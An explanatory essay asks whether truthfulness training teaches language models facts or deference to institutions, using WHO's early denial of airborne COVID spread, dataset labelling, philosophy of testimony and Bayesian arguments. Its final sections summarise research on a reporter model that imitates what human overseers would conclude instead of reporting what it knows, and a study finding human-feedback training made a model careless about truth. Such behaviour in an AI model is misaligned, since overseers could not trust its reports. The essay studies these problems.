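# Do truthfulness training signals teach language models facts or deference to institutional consensus?

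## What the question asks and how models are trained on truth

Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They write by predicting, piece by piece, how a text is likely to continue, and a likely continuation can be false. To make false answers rarer, developers train and test models on statements already marked true or false. A truthfulness signal is any label, reward or rating that marks statements this way during training. A reference label is the answer that a dataset records as correct, whoever decided it. Dataset builders cannot investigate thousands of statements themselves, so they mostly take their labels from encyclopedias, scientific reviews, fact-checkers, public agencies or hired raters. A model trained on those labels may learn to track what is true, or it may learn to repeat what such sources say. The two are hard to tell apart because the sources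 are usually right.

A disease is airborne if people catch it by breathing in fine particles that hang in the air. On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) wrote, "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne". *Changing views of how COVID spreads*, a timeline of WHO's statements, dates the agency's first use of the word "airborne" for the virus to 23 December 2021. Between those dates, Cui and Lee (2020) built *CoAID*, a dataset that sorts short claims about the disease into true and fake, drawing on WHO's website, WHO's Twitter account and the health site Medical News Today. They counted "COVID-19 is airborne" among the ten most common claims on Twitter. Anyone who relied on WHO to label that claim in April 2020 would have marked a true claim false.

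Suppose a developer trains a model on that label, along with thousands of others from the same agencies, nearly all of them correct. Afterwards, the model answers "no" when a user asks whether the virus is airborne. It would give the same answer whether it had learned one mistaken fact, a general habit of siding with the WHO, or just a habit of saying "no" to alarming claims about viruses.

### Where truth enters the training

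Most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining. Developers train it on a huge amount of text, largely from the web, adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that it gets better at predicting the next word. Nobody labels the text as true or false. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argued in *Truthful AI* (2021) that this trains a model to imitate what people write, including their misconceptions. For example, the answers from OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) included claims that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck and that humans typically use 10% of their brain. Because larger models imitate better, Evans and colleagues did not expect size alone to fix the problem, though they called their argument speculative.

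Pretrained models distinguish true statements from false ones to some degree. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) summarises several studies that found this distinction inside the models, and describes the "truth" they encode as consistency with the majority of examples in the training data. Consistency with the majority is a useful stand-in for truth as long as errors in the data are scattered.

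*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tests whether small language models prefer correct solutions when wrong ones are equally common. Krestnikov trained the models from scratch on mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then measured the share of probability each model gave to the correct solution, against every wrong solution the error generator could have written. A model that only copied frequencies would score 50%. With random errors, a model of 86 million parameters scored 59.0%, and smaller ones showed no preference for the correct solution. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the scores ranged from 43.5% to 48.8%, and Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50% to the length of the solutions. Models did favor the correct solution over one false rule that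 was constructed differently, but the experiments do not explain why. An institutional error is closer to the consistent kind than to the random kind, because many pages repeat it in much the same form. However, these were tiny models doing school mathematics, so the results only hint at what happens in pretraining and do not measure how a large model treats a health agency's mistake.

After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model by training it further on a much smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, typically questions paired with the answers they want. Truth enters the training through the choice of answers. Labels that mark claims as true can be cruder than the word suggests. *Natural Language Inference with Self-Attention for Veracity Assessment of Pandemic Claims* (Arana-Catania, Kochkina and colleagues, 2022) merged several collections of COVID-19 claims into one dataset,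 PANACEA, to train programs that judge claims true or false. In the published file, *Panacea Dataset LARGE*, the headline "Could Zinc Help Fight COVID-19?" is a question, which can't be true or false, but it is labelled True because it came from WebMD, a publisher classed as trusted.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, receives a score for each, and shifts towards the kind that scores well. The score very often comes from a reward model, a second model trained to grade answers. In the usual procedure, which *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes, people compare several answers to the same question, and developers train the reward model on those comparisons, then use its scores to train the language model. Preference optimisation also uses comparisons but can skip the reward model. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method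 of this sort, developers collect pairs of answers with the better one marked, and adjust the language model directly so that the better answer becomes more probable relative to the worse.

In both procedures, the comparisons teach truthfulness only to the extent that the people making them know the truth and reward it, and they may reward something else. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured how closely a model's claims followed the information in front of it, using Cramér's V, a statistic that runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The figure fell from 0.575 before training on human feedback to 0.269 afterwards. The study attributes the drop to a loss of commitment to reporting the truth, because the model's own estimates of the facts had not worsened as much.

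Developers who want a signal aimed more squarely at truth can compute the reward from labels and documents. *FARCA* (2026) adds up three parts:

R = R(format) + R(answer) + R(fact)

The format term is +1 if the output has the required layout and −1 otherwise. The answer term is +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for an incorrect one. The fact term is a reliability-weighted average of how well a body of evidence supports the checkable statements in the model's reasoning. Changing the answer's mark from incorrect to correct therefore raises the total by two points, and someone must already have decided which answer counts as correct. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes two reward designs for longer answers. One splits the answer into single claims and credits those that retrieved documents support. The other checks whether the answer as a whole contradicts the documents. *From Refuse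 to Richness* (2026) lists several other tests and training methods that rely on similar checks.

These designs use documents as a proxy for the facts. PANACEA's main evidence library, for instance, consisted of 19,954 web pages from the WHO, WebMD and the public health agencies of the United States and the European Union. A reward computed from the WHO's pages of April 2020 would have penalised a model for writing that the COVID-19 virus was airborne.

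### Truth and the various kinds of endorsement

Correspondence means that a statement matches how the world is, whatever anyone believes about it. Deference means accepting a claim because a person or body regarded as authoritative endorses it. The two often go together. For example, someone who takes the WHO's word that 5G mobile networks do not spread COVID-19 is deferring and has a true belief.

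Evans and colleagues call a system truthful if what it asserts is true, and honest if it asserts only what it believes. A model that had learned the WHO's error could therefore repeat it honestly. The model in *Machine Bullshit*, by contrast, had the facts but became careless about reporting them.

People also confuse different kinds of endorsement. An expert consensus is the view that most qualified researchers share. An official position is what a government agency or similar body states, and it can differ from the researchers' view. According to *Communicating scientific uncertainty in a rapidly evolving situation*, 239 scientists in 32 countries signed an open letter in 2020 asking the WHO to revise its advice on airborne spread, and the WHO replied that the evidence was unconvincing. The letter did not amount to a consensus, and there may not have been one at the time. But a model that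 repeated the WHO's advice as "what scientists say" would have misreported both the state of the field and the behaviour of the virus.

A fact-checker's verdict is a journalist's rating of a specific wording of a claim. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, uses six grades that run from "true" down to "pants-fire". Other organisations use different criteria, and Arana-Catania and colleagues had to review the various labels before they could reduce them to True and False. A verdict is not always independent of official sources, because a fact-checker who relies on a health agency will pass on that agency's mistakes.

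Truthfulness training is often meant to overcome majority opinion. Many people believe that humans use only 10% of their brains, and TruthfulQA, a widely used test, consists of questions meant to elicit popular errors like this one. A model that rejects such an error has shown some independence from popular opinion, but it may still be deferring to the experts who corrected the error.

### What a model could learn

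A model could learn three lessons from truthfulness signals. It could learn to track the facts, answering from whatever evidence it has about the world. It could learn to match the endorsed view, answering as the authority behind the labels would. Or it could learn to imitate the style of answers labelled true, picking up features of wording that predict the label regardless of content, such as length or an opening "No". This imitation could include a debunking posture, a tendency to treat claims as myths whether or not they are false.

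Manner is a serious candidate for what truthfulness training teaches. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examined published methods of training for factual accuracy and found that several rewarded length, format or brevity instead. One reward rose with the number of claims in a biography that the evidence supported but that were irrelevant to the question. PANACEA has the same weakness because of its sources. The largest, a database of fact-checking articles, supplied 11,647 false claims and no true ones, while many of the true claims are headlines from health sites. A program could therefore score well by telling headlines from rumours. However, *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* reports that models given enough training also develop an encoding of truth that does not depend on vocabulary, though more slowly than they learn to link truthfulness with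 an encyclopedic style. Researchers can test for reliance on surface cues by rewording a claim without changing its content.

Telling fact-tracking from matching the endorsed view is harder. It depends on whether the endorsed view happens to be right:

| | Endorsed view is right | Endorsed view is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model agrees with it** | Fits tracking the facts and fits matching the endorsed view | Fits matching the endorsed view |
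| **Model disagrees with it** | Fits neither | Fits tracking the facts |

When the endorsed view is right, a model that learned facts and a model that learned deference give the same answer, so more questions of that kind can't distinguish them. The formal version of this argument concerns what any finite set of labels can establish about the rule behind a model's answers. The right-hand column lists questions on which the endorsed answer and the true answer differ, so the model's reply shows which one it follows.

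A model that contradicts every authority will also contradict the mistaken ones, so disagreement with a mistaken authority is evidence of fact-tracking only if the model agrees with authorities when they are right. The model must also have had access to evidence that the authority was wrong. In the case of airborne spread it arguably did, since reports suggesting such spread were already circulating when the WHO issued its denial. Many replies also fit neither row of the table. Evans and colleagues would allow a truthful system to contradict a consensus if it does so without undue confidence, though they might require it to say what the consensus is. In April 2020, a model would have served its user well by giving the WHO's position and adding that many researchers doubted it.

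A disagreement between the evidence and an institution also stops being useful for telling facts from deference once the institution accepts the evidence. The WHO conceded in July 2020 that short-range airborne spread in crowded, badly ventilated rooms could not be ruled out, and by April 2021 it was describing particles that stay suspended in the air. A model trained on today's text can say that COVID-19 is airborne by following either the evidence or the WHO.

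### What is at stake in either direction

Institutional errors can do a great deal of harm. In *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission*, Jimenez, Marr and colleagues (2022) argue that the slow acceptance of airborne spread led to worse control of the pandemic. They say earlier acceptance would have brought earlier advice on masks and ventilation, and less spending on disinfecting surfaces and putting up plastic screens. Several of them had argued for airborne spread during the dispute, but the Lancet Commission on the pandemic, cited in *Science for Pandemic Preparedness*, also faulted international authorities for taking many months to acknowledge the airborne route. A deferential chatbot would have repeated the error to everyone who asked. Evans and colleagues worry about a longer-lasting effect, in which a fixed arbiter of truth for AI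 systems makes people slower to find and correct mistakes.

Rejecting authority can also cause harm. Cui and Lee mention 77 mobile phone masts that people set on fire because they believed 5G spreads COVID-19, and an Arizona man who died after swallowing a form of chloroquine to protect himself. The WHO was right about 5G, and a model that had learned to distrust the WHO would have been wrong.

A model that dissents from the endorsed view without evidence can score much worse than one that defers. For example, if the endorsed view is right on 95 of 100 yes-or-no questions, a model that always defers scores 95. A second model dissents on 20 questions chosen at random. On average, it gets 19 of them wrong that deferring would have gotten right and corrects one error, so it scores 77. Dissent raises the score only if the endorsed view is wrong on more than half of the questions where the model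 dissents, and a model needs evidence of its own to find those questions.

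## What philosophers say about learning from testimony and expert agreement

People, too, learn most of what they know from statements they cannot check. Philosophers call this learning from testimony, a term that covers anything one person tells another, from street directions to a paper in a medical journal. Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, notes that most philosophers accept that people gain knowledge this way. They disagree about how and when this happens, and so about when taking someone's word is a good way to reach the truth.

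### Whether trust needs evidence

In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), Hume held that people trust reports only because they have found that reports usually match the facts. On this view, trust should be no stronger than the experience that supports it. Hume concluded that a hearer should believe a report of a miracle only if its falsehood would be even more miraculous. The same reasoning applies to ordinary unlikely events. Suppose an event happens once in a thousand cases, and a witness reports correctly 99% of the time whether or not it happened. When the witness says it happened, the chance that it did is only about 9%, because false reports of the event outnumber true ones by roughly ten to one.

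Thomas Reid, who published *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* in 1764, thought people have an innate tendency to accept what others tell them. According to *Refining Reid's principle of credulity*, he held that this tendency has no limits in children and that adults gradually learn to resist it. Reid thought people learn whom to doubt from experience. Hume thought they also need experience to learn whom to believe.

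The modern versions are called reductionism and non-reductionism. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* explains, reductionists hold that perception, memory and inference can justify all reliance on testimony, while non-reductionists hold that testimony justifies belief in its own right. C. A. J. Coady argued for the second view in *Testimony* (1992). He pointed out that no one has personally checked enough reports to establish that people are generally reliable, and that most of the "experience" Hume appealed to had reached him through other people. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, is less sure that reductionism is hopeless. A small child hears adults talk about things they can all see, such as the cat or the toy under the piano, and so may gather good evidence early that speakers tend to know what they are talking about.

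Other philosophers take positions in between. Elizabeth Fricker expects hearers to watch each speaker for signs of insincerity or incompetence, but not to prove that testimony in general is reliable. Jennifer Lackey argues that the hearer needs positive reasons for trust and that the speaker's statement must in fact be reliable, though the speaker need not believe it. In her best-known example, a creationist schoolteacher teaches evolution from good sources, and the pupils come to know something their teacher rejects.

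The two sides disagree mostly about whether a hearer may trust a speaker by default. Both can accept that evidence about the speaker strengthens or cancels that trust. Goldman imagines a driver resting with closed eyes while someone nearby describes the passing cars. The driver may reasonably believe the descriptions until she opens her eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. A default right to trust also doesn't help when two speakers contradict each other, because the hearer cannot believe both.

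### Relying on experts

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, starts from beliefs he holds without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. In his analysis of such beliefs, one person, B, has good reasons to think that another, A, has good reasons to believe a claim, p. B's belief in p can be rational even if B cannot carry out, judge or even understand A's inquiry. But B's reasons support the claim that A knows the subject and add nothing to the case for p, which is exactly as strong as A's evidence makes it. A chain of trust is therefore sound only if someone at the end of it has the evidence.

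Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, who found 47 events of the kind they wanted among some 300,000 they had measured. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took about 50 more. Many of the authors could not have said how a given number in the paper came about. Hardwig concludes that either people can know things at second hand or the group knows the result and no single member does.

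He concludes that lay people should normally not make up their own minds where expert opinion exists, because someone who reads up on a disease and then diagnoses it will usually do worse than a doctor. He allows exceptions when the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, is covering for colleagues or is giving in to pressure from them. He also admits that lay people have no rational way to choose when the best experts disagree.

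How far this lesson applies depends on who counts as an expert. For Hardwig, an expert is someone who has carried out a sustained inquiry, whether or not the resulting view is true. Goldman requires many true beliefs in the field and the skill to answer new questions correctly, and he separates such experts from people who merely have the reputation. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, doubts that the two groups overlap as much as people assume. He cites research in which experts making judgements under uncertainty did not do significantly better than novices, or even than chance. This is a serious problem for deferring to experts on forecasts and hard diagnoses, but less of one for questions they can settle by measurement.

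### How a novice can choose between experts

Goldman thinks that novices can sometimes do what Hardwig says they cannot, and choose rationally between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence that they might use:

- the arguments each expert gives
- the number of other experts who agree with each of them
- credentials and ratings from people who assess experts
- the experts' interests and biases
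- their track records.

Novices usually can't assess experts' arguments, but they can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't, and infer that the first knows more. Goldman treats this as weak evidence. He trusts quickness and polish even less, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can have both without knowing the subject.

Institutions certify people who have mastered the certifiers' methods and accepted their basic claims, so a degree mainly shows that its holder agrees with earlier experts. Checking credentials is therefore closer to counting how many experts agree than it seems. Evidence about experts' interests is easier to find and can matter a lot. Goldman cites research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A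 bias shared by a whole field is much harder for an outsider to spot.

Track records may be the best evidence of expertise, but checking them seems to require knowledge that novices lack. Goldman answers that a question can be beyond novices at one time and easy for them later. For example, few people in 2001 could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the town will be able to tell on the day. A novice who sees someone get many such questions right in advance can conclude that this person has a method that works, without learning the method. The same goes for a mechanic whose repairs keep working, because there are so many possible repairs that luck is an unlikely explanation. Once novices have verified a few experts this way, they can extend some trust to the people those experts train or recommend.

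The method has limits. A juror cannot look up an expert witness's past record, and in some disputes the answer never becomes plain to everybody. Deciding which past successes are relevant to the question may also take some expertise. Goldman calls his own conclusion mixed.

### Deference as a formula

Philosophers who work with degrees of belief can state full deference exactly. Write Cr for the hearer's credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and read the vertical bar as "given that":

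Cr(A | expert's credence in A is x) = x

A hearer who obeys this rule and learns that a weather forecaster is 80% sure of rain becomes 80% sure too, whatever she thought before. The rule is sensible when the forecaster is well calibrated (it rains on 80% of the days given an 80% chance) and knows everything relevant that the hearer knows. It fails in several kinds of cases:

- **Poor calibration.** If it has rained on only 60% of the days when this forecaster said 80%, the hearer should be 60% sure.
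- **Extra evidence.** If the hearer can see rain through the window and the forecaster can't, she should adopt the credence the forecaster would have after looking out of the window.
- **More than one expert.** A hearer cannot match one expert's 80% and another's 30%. Matching is wrong even when experts agree, if each has independent evidence. Suppose A starts at even odds, and two calibrated experts separately reach 90%. Together they justify about 98.8%, because each multiplies the odds by nine.
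- **Announcements that hide doubt.** The rule takes an expert's credence as its input, and hearers often get a public statement instead. Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), recounts how leading American geneticists issued a consensus report on atomic radiation in 1956 that hid major disagreements about safe doses. They worried that physicists would otherwise claim the subject, and they thought the public would cope badly with uncertainty. Readers who matched the confidence of the report would have been surer than its authors.

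Under the formula, the expert's credence overrides whatever the hearer thought before. Linda Zagzebski defends a view close to this in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), where she says she aims to defend belief on authority against the modern assumption that each person is his or her own final authority. On her view, the fact that an authority believes something replaces the hearer's own reasons rather than adding to them. She argues that if the authority is right more often than the hearer, a hearer who lets her own judgement change the outcome will be wrong more often than one who simply defers. Lackey answers that hearers should treat an expert as an adviser, whose word is evidence to weigh with the rest, even if it is very strong evidence, because a hearer who has set her own reasons aside cannot notice when an authority says something absurd.

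The two views lead to different levels of confidence and, when the hearer has strong evidence of her own, can lead to different answers. Suppose a yes-or-no question has even odds, an expert is right 90% of the time, the hearer's own judgement is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. A hearer who replaces her own reasons with the expert's answer is always 90% confident in it. A hearer who weighs her reasons alongside it is 95.5% confident when her own judgement agrees and 79.4% confident when it doesn't. Both give the expert's answer every time. But if the hearer has evidence against the expert's answer, of a kind that is right 95% of the time, that answer is only 32% likely to be true, and the hearer who weighs her reasons rejects it. Zagzebski could say that the expert is no longer an authority for her on this question, but the hearer has to consult her own evidence to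 find that out.

### When agreement is evidence

It seems natural that a claim becomes more credible with every expert who endorses it. Goldman shows that this depends on how the experts came to agree. Let H be a claim that experts X and Y both believe. The strength of their joint support is the probability that both would believe H if it were true, divided by the probability that both would believe it if it were false. This ratio splits into two factors:

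[P(X believes H | H true) / P(X believes H | H false)] × [P(Y believes H | X believes H, H true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, H false)]

If Y is a disciple who believes whatever X believes, both probabilities in the second factor are 1, so the factor is 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. The same is true if Y follows X only 40% of the time, as long as Y is equally likely to follow X when X is right and when X is wrong. Y's agreement counts only if Y had some chance of catching X's mistakes, perhaps by running a separate experiment or by testing X's reasons before accepting them.

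Suppose X believes 80% of true claims of this sort and 20% of false ones. X's endorsement then multiplies the odds that a claim is true by four, which raises a 50% probability to 80%. Agreement from a second, independent expert who is equally reliable raises it to 94%, but agreement from a thousand disciples who believe whatever X believes leaves it at 80%.

David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting how many experts hold each view is often a bad idea, but denies that dependent opinions are always worthless. He argues that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. A follower's opinion can add evidence if the hearer does not know how reliable X is and the follower chose X after checking X's record. Followers who never checked X's record supply no such evidence.

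The Condorcet jury theorem, which goes back to the eighteenth-century French mathematician of that name, shows how powerful independent agreement can be. Suppose that each of 101 judges answers a yes-or-no question, that each is right with probability 0.6, and that their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are. The chance of this is the sum, for k from 51 to 101, of

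C(101, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(101 − k)

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to pick k judges out of 101. The sum comes to about 97.9%. With more judges it approaches 100%. If each judge were right only 40% of the time, the majority would be right just 2.1% of the time, so adding judges makes a group worse when its members tend towards error.

Real judges read the same textbooks and rely on the same data, and the result changes a great deal when their errors have a common cause. In each row below, a single judge is still right 60% of the time:

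| How the judges form their answers | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| Independently | 97.9% |
| On a random half of questions all copy one source that is right 60% of the time, otherwise independently | 78.9% |
| All always copy that source | 60% |
| Independently, but each is right 70% of the time on four-fifths of questions and 20% of the time on misleading ones | 80% |

In the last case, no judge copies another, but their errors are correlated because some questions mislead nearly everyone, for instance when the available evidence supports the wrong answer. The size of the majority is also a poor guide to whether it is right, since about 71 of the 101 judges agree on the right answer to ordinary questions, while about 81 agree on the wrong answer to misleading ones. The same caution applies to agreement among language models trained on much the same text.

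### When consensus rests on knowledge

Goldman's test assesses experts as individuals, and Miller argues that this misses how science works. Researchers divide the labour and rely on one another's results, which makes their opinions dependent but often improves their conclusions. The criticism is only partly fair, since Goldman gives credit to an expert who has tested a colleague's reasons. But Miller is right that dependence can be good or bad, and that outsiders need some way to tell which it is.

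Miller's own proposal is to ask what best explains the agreement. Knowledge is one possible explanation. Others are luck, a shared bias, or a decision to present a united front, as the geneticists did in 1956. He thinks knowledge is the best explanation when three conditions hold together:

1. **Social calibration.** The researchers share standards of evidence, formal methods and a basic picture of what they are studying, so that they really agree on the same thing. They need not share every interpretation. Physicists dispute what quantum mechanics means while using the same mathematics.
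2. **Apparent consilience of evidence.** Different lines of evidence seem to point to the same conclusion, and the group is not ignoring or suppressing contrary evidence.
3. **Social diversity.** The people who agree differ in background, interests and funding.

Agreement among different kinds of people is not enough if their evidence isn't varied too. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers, but the actual cause was bacteria. Miller finds several separate reasons the mistake lasted. A prominent scientist had published what looked like a refutation of the bacterial theory in 1954, accepted physiology implied that bacteria could not live in the stomach, and drug companies earned more from long-term antacids than they would have from a single course of antibiotics. These unrelated pressures led different people to the same error, so a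 consensus can look broad and still be wrong.

Varied evidence is not enough either. Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, supported by population studies and chemical analyses of smoke. A reader then learns that tobacco companies funded all the work. The evidence looks as varied as before, but the funding now explains the agreement better than knowledge does.

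The conditions can be met to different degrees, and meeting them guarantees nothing. They are also hard for an outsider to check, because judging whether a field's evidence converges, or whether someone has suppressed the evidence that doesn't, takes a good deal of knowledge about the field, though checking who funded the studies is much easier. Miller (2024) returned to the problem in a short book that also discusses how to deal with scientific dissent.

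### Official accounts and conspiracy theories

Philosophers also disagree about whether an account's official status alone gives people a reason to believe it. Much of this debate concerns conspiracy theories. Coady (2007) defends conspiracy theorists against the charge of irrationality. *Should We be Generalists about Official Stories?* (Mittendorf, 2023) reports that Coady defines a conspiracy theory as an account that contradicts the official one, and points out that the official account can involve just as much of a conspiracy. On this definition, a conspiracy theory lacks official backing but could still be true.

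In *Radically Socialized Knowledge and Conspiracy Theories*, Levy (2007) replies that it matters who made the account official. As Mittendorf explains the distinction, endorsement by a political authority is no sign that an account is true, but endorsement by epistemic authorities, the people and bodies whose job is to find things out, makes a conflicting conspiracy theory unwarranted on the face of it. Levy argues that knowledge is a social product, so an intellectual who embraces a conspiracy theory risks losing contact with the community of inquirers, and with it the means to evaluate the theory properly. Barker defends a similar position by treating the rejection of a theory by credible authorities as evidence, a reason to think that its supporters have misjudged the case. Levy and Coady were still arguing in 2020, when Coady complained in *Reply to Neil Levy's 'Is Conspiracy Theorising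 Irrational'* that he did not recognise the problem Levy described or hold the solution Levy attributed to him.

Levy's distinction is useful but hard to apply. Mittendorf summarises objections from Tim Hayward, who accepts that accounts from epistemic authorities usually deserve deference. Hayward would suspend that deference when members of the public who normally accept such accounts seriously contest one. He also notes that political or economic interests can capture an epistemic authority, and that experts earn their standing through open debate, which an official story tends to shut down. Mittendorf rejects any general rule for or against such accounts and recommends judging each on its merits. This is difficult for people who cannot judge the merits themselves, which is the problem Hardwig started with.

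The WHO's early denial of airborne spread is a difficult case for Levy's distinction because the agency is an expert body that also answers to governments. It was reasonable to presume that the agency was right, but people who did so ended up with a false belief. After the scientists' open letter appeared, even people who could not follow the physics of small particles had good grounds to lower their confidence, because they could see that the critics were numerous and qualified. They would still have had to ask how independent those critics were of one another.

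### Trust that responds to reliability

Deference can lead to truth, and for most people on most questions it is the best way available to reach it. It works when the trusted source has the evidence and the hearer has some way of noticing when a source lacks it. A language model in training is poorly placed to notice this, because its labels often come without information about who assigned them or how often that person has been right. Its other training text does contain a great deal of relevant information, such as retractions, failed predictions and reports of who paid for a study.

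Suppose two learners both accept whatever a particular health agency says, one because the agency is official and the other because its past statements have held up. They give the same answers until the agency's predictions start to fail, or it comes out that a manufacturer wrote its advice. Only the second learner then becomes more cautious. To find out which kind of learner a model is, researchers can keep a claim the same, vary its source's record, interests or independence, and see whether the model becomes more or less likely to accept it.

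## Why labels alone cannot show which rule a model has learned

A model's training labels can't show whether it has learned to track facts or to follow an authority, so researchers need to experiment on its answers.

Let t(x) be the true answer to a question x, c(x) the answer an authority endorses, and y the label. Training compares the model's answer with y and adjusts the model to reduce the mismatch. It never compares the answer with t(x) or c(x) directly, so everything depends on how y relates to them:

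1. **The true and endorsed answers agree on every training question.** The label y matches both, so a model that computes t and a model that computes c both fit perfectly. Any score based on their answers comes out the same, however many questions the developer adds.
2. **The answers differ on some questions, and the developer copied y from c(x).** The rule c still fits every label, while t misses each of these. Training favours c.
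3. **The answers differ, and somebody found out the truth and used it as the label.** Training now favours t over c. But the rule "answer as the person who wrote the label would" fits too.

Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of probability:

P(t | labels) / P(c | labels) = [P(t) / P(c)] × [P(labels | t) / P(labels | c)]

When the two rules agree on every training question, the last factor is 1, and the labels don't change the odds. Which rule the model learns then depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to learn some rules over others that fit equally well.

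### A thousand questions with thirty errors

Suppose a developer has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the endorsed view is right on 970 of them. The table shows how many labels each rule fits, depending on how the developer handles the other 30.

| Training labels | Follow the truth | Follow the endorsed view | Follow whoever wrote the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 copied from the endorsed view | 970 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
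| The 30 errors left out | 970 of 970 | 970 of 970 | 970 of 970 |
| All 30 errors corrected | 1,000 | 970 | 1,000 |
| 20 errors corrected, 10 missed | 990 | 980 | 1,000 |

Leaving out the original authority's errors produces a tie between the truth and that authority's views. Correcting the errors favours the truth over those views, but no row favours the truth over the beliefs of whoever wrote the labels.

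A difference of 30 labels in 1,000 matters a lot in training. The usual training loss for each label is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model assigned to that label. Over the 1,000 questions, a model that follows the truth and allows for a 3% error rate has a total loss of about 194 bits, while a model that predicts the endorsed answers with certainty has a loss of zero. An ideal learner that weighs fit against simplicity would therefore favor the truth only if it is at least 194 bits simpler to represent than the endorsed view.

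A model could also learn the truth and memorise the 30 exceptions. It would then fit every label and still answer new questions according to the facts, so a perfect fit to mistaken labels does not prove deference. Recording which 30 of the 1,000 questions are exceptions takes about 191 bits if they are scattered at random. If all 30 follow from one false premise, such as that a virus spreads only through droplets and surfaces, storing that premise may take far fewer bits. Real neural networks don't minimise storage exactly, but the comparison shows why the pattern of the errors matters as well as their number.

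Testing on more questions labelled in the same way would make the problem worse by favouring the deferential model, which would score 100% on average, compared with 97% for the fact-tracking model. A third kind of rule, based on surface cues, might also fit most of the labels.

### Reporting what is so or what a judge would say

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a version of this problem in which an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. Some sequences would let a thief take the diamond and leave a convincing picture of it in front of the camera. To forecast the footage correctly, the predictor must in some sense represent the theft, even though a person watching the video would see nothing wrong.

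The developers therefore train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They can train it only on cases that people can label. Christiano and colleagues describe two possible reporters. The direct translator converts the predictor's own information about the vault into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer. The two do equally well in training if the labellers make no mistakes, but the human simulator does better if they make even one, because it copies the mistake.

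The human simulator corresponds to a model that has learned the endorsed view. Christiano and colleagues note that a predictor may already contain a good model of human behaviour, which the reporter could reuse. A language model can learn the endorsed view even more easily, because its pretraining text includes much of what health agencies and fact-checkers have written.

The paper first considers better labels. For example, one person could secretly tamper with the camera and then label the video according to what really happened. This penalises a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer. But a reporter could instead imitate an extremely thorough viewer who checks for every trick a person might think of, and it would still miss tricks that no person understands. Giving the labellers AI assistants would help them catch more tricks, but not all of them. The bottom row of the table has the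 same problem, because better checkers correct more errors but the model can still learn to agree with the checkers.

### Attempts to break the tie

Even if labels cannot separate the two reporters, training might favour the translator in some other way. Christiano and colleagues propose several penalties that might do this and, for each one, try to construct a case where it fails.

A penalty on complexity might favour the translator over the human simulator, because the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the translator needs only something like a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and human ones. But the dictionary grows with the predictor, whereas the simulator's size depends only on the human, so at some point imitating a person becomes simpler than translating. For example, if a predictor represents the world as fields and atoms, a translator needs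 a long chain of definitions to find the people in a room.

Developers could try to favour the translator by penalising slow reporters, since the simulator must reproduce a person's reasoning about the evidence, while the translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. However, imitating human reasoning about the training questions might take little computation, and looking things up in an enormous predictor might take a lot. Christiano and colleagues consider this objection weaker than the first, since a dataset of sufficiently hard questions might give the translator a lasting advantage.

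A related proposal penalises reporters that depend on the predicted video, because the translator should be able to answer from facts the predictor computes earlier. But this penalty can favour the simulator. If a thief disables the camera first and decides later whether to steal the diamond, the predictor can compute what people will believe before it can compute what will happen.

Developers could check whether a reporter's answers are consistent across similar cases. If two break-ins are almost identical and the reporter reports tampering only where a person could see it, it is probably imitating people. But a reporter could learn to give answers that pass every check people know how to apply. For example, if officials wrongly say that an airborne disease is not airborne, a developer might ask a model whether the disease is airborne and whether people can catch it from air that an infected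 person breathed out an hour earlier. The second question would expose a model that had memorised only the official sentence, but not one that had learned a coherent but mistaken official theory, because that model would answer "no" to both questions.

The Alignment Research Center also offered prizes for new ideas. Its *ELK prize results* describes 197 proposals, 32 of which won prizes, and groups most of the proposals by the counterexample that defeats them. One winning proposal was to require a reporter's answers to change gradually when the world changes gradually. A human simulator would fail this test if a thief raised a fake picture faster and faster, because its answer would flip as soon as the picture went up between two camera frames. But if the predictor stores its information as sentences, a small change inside it, such as adding the word "not", can represent a large change in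 the world, and the translator's answers would jump instead.

These counterexamples show only that each method could fail. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works no matter how the predictor is built, and Christiano put the chance that one exists at perhaps 50%. Ordinary training might still produce the translator in many cases.

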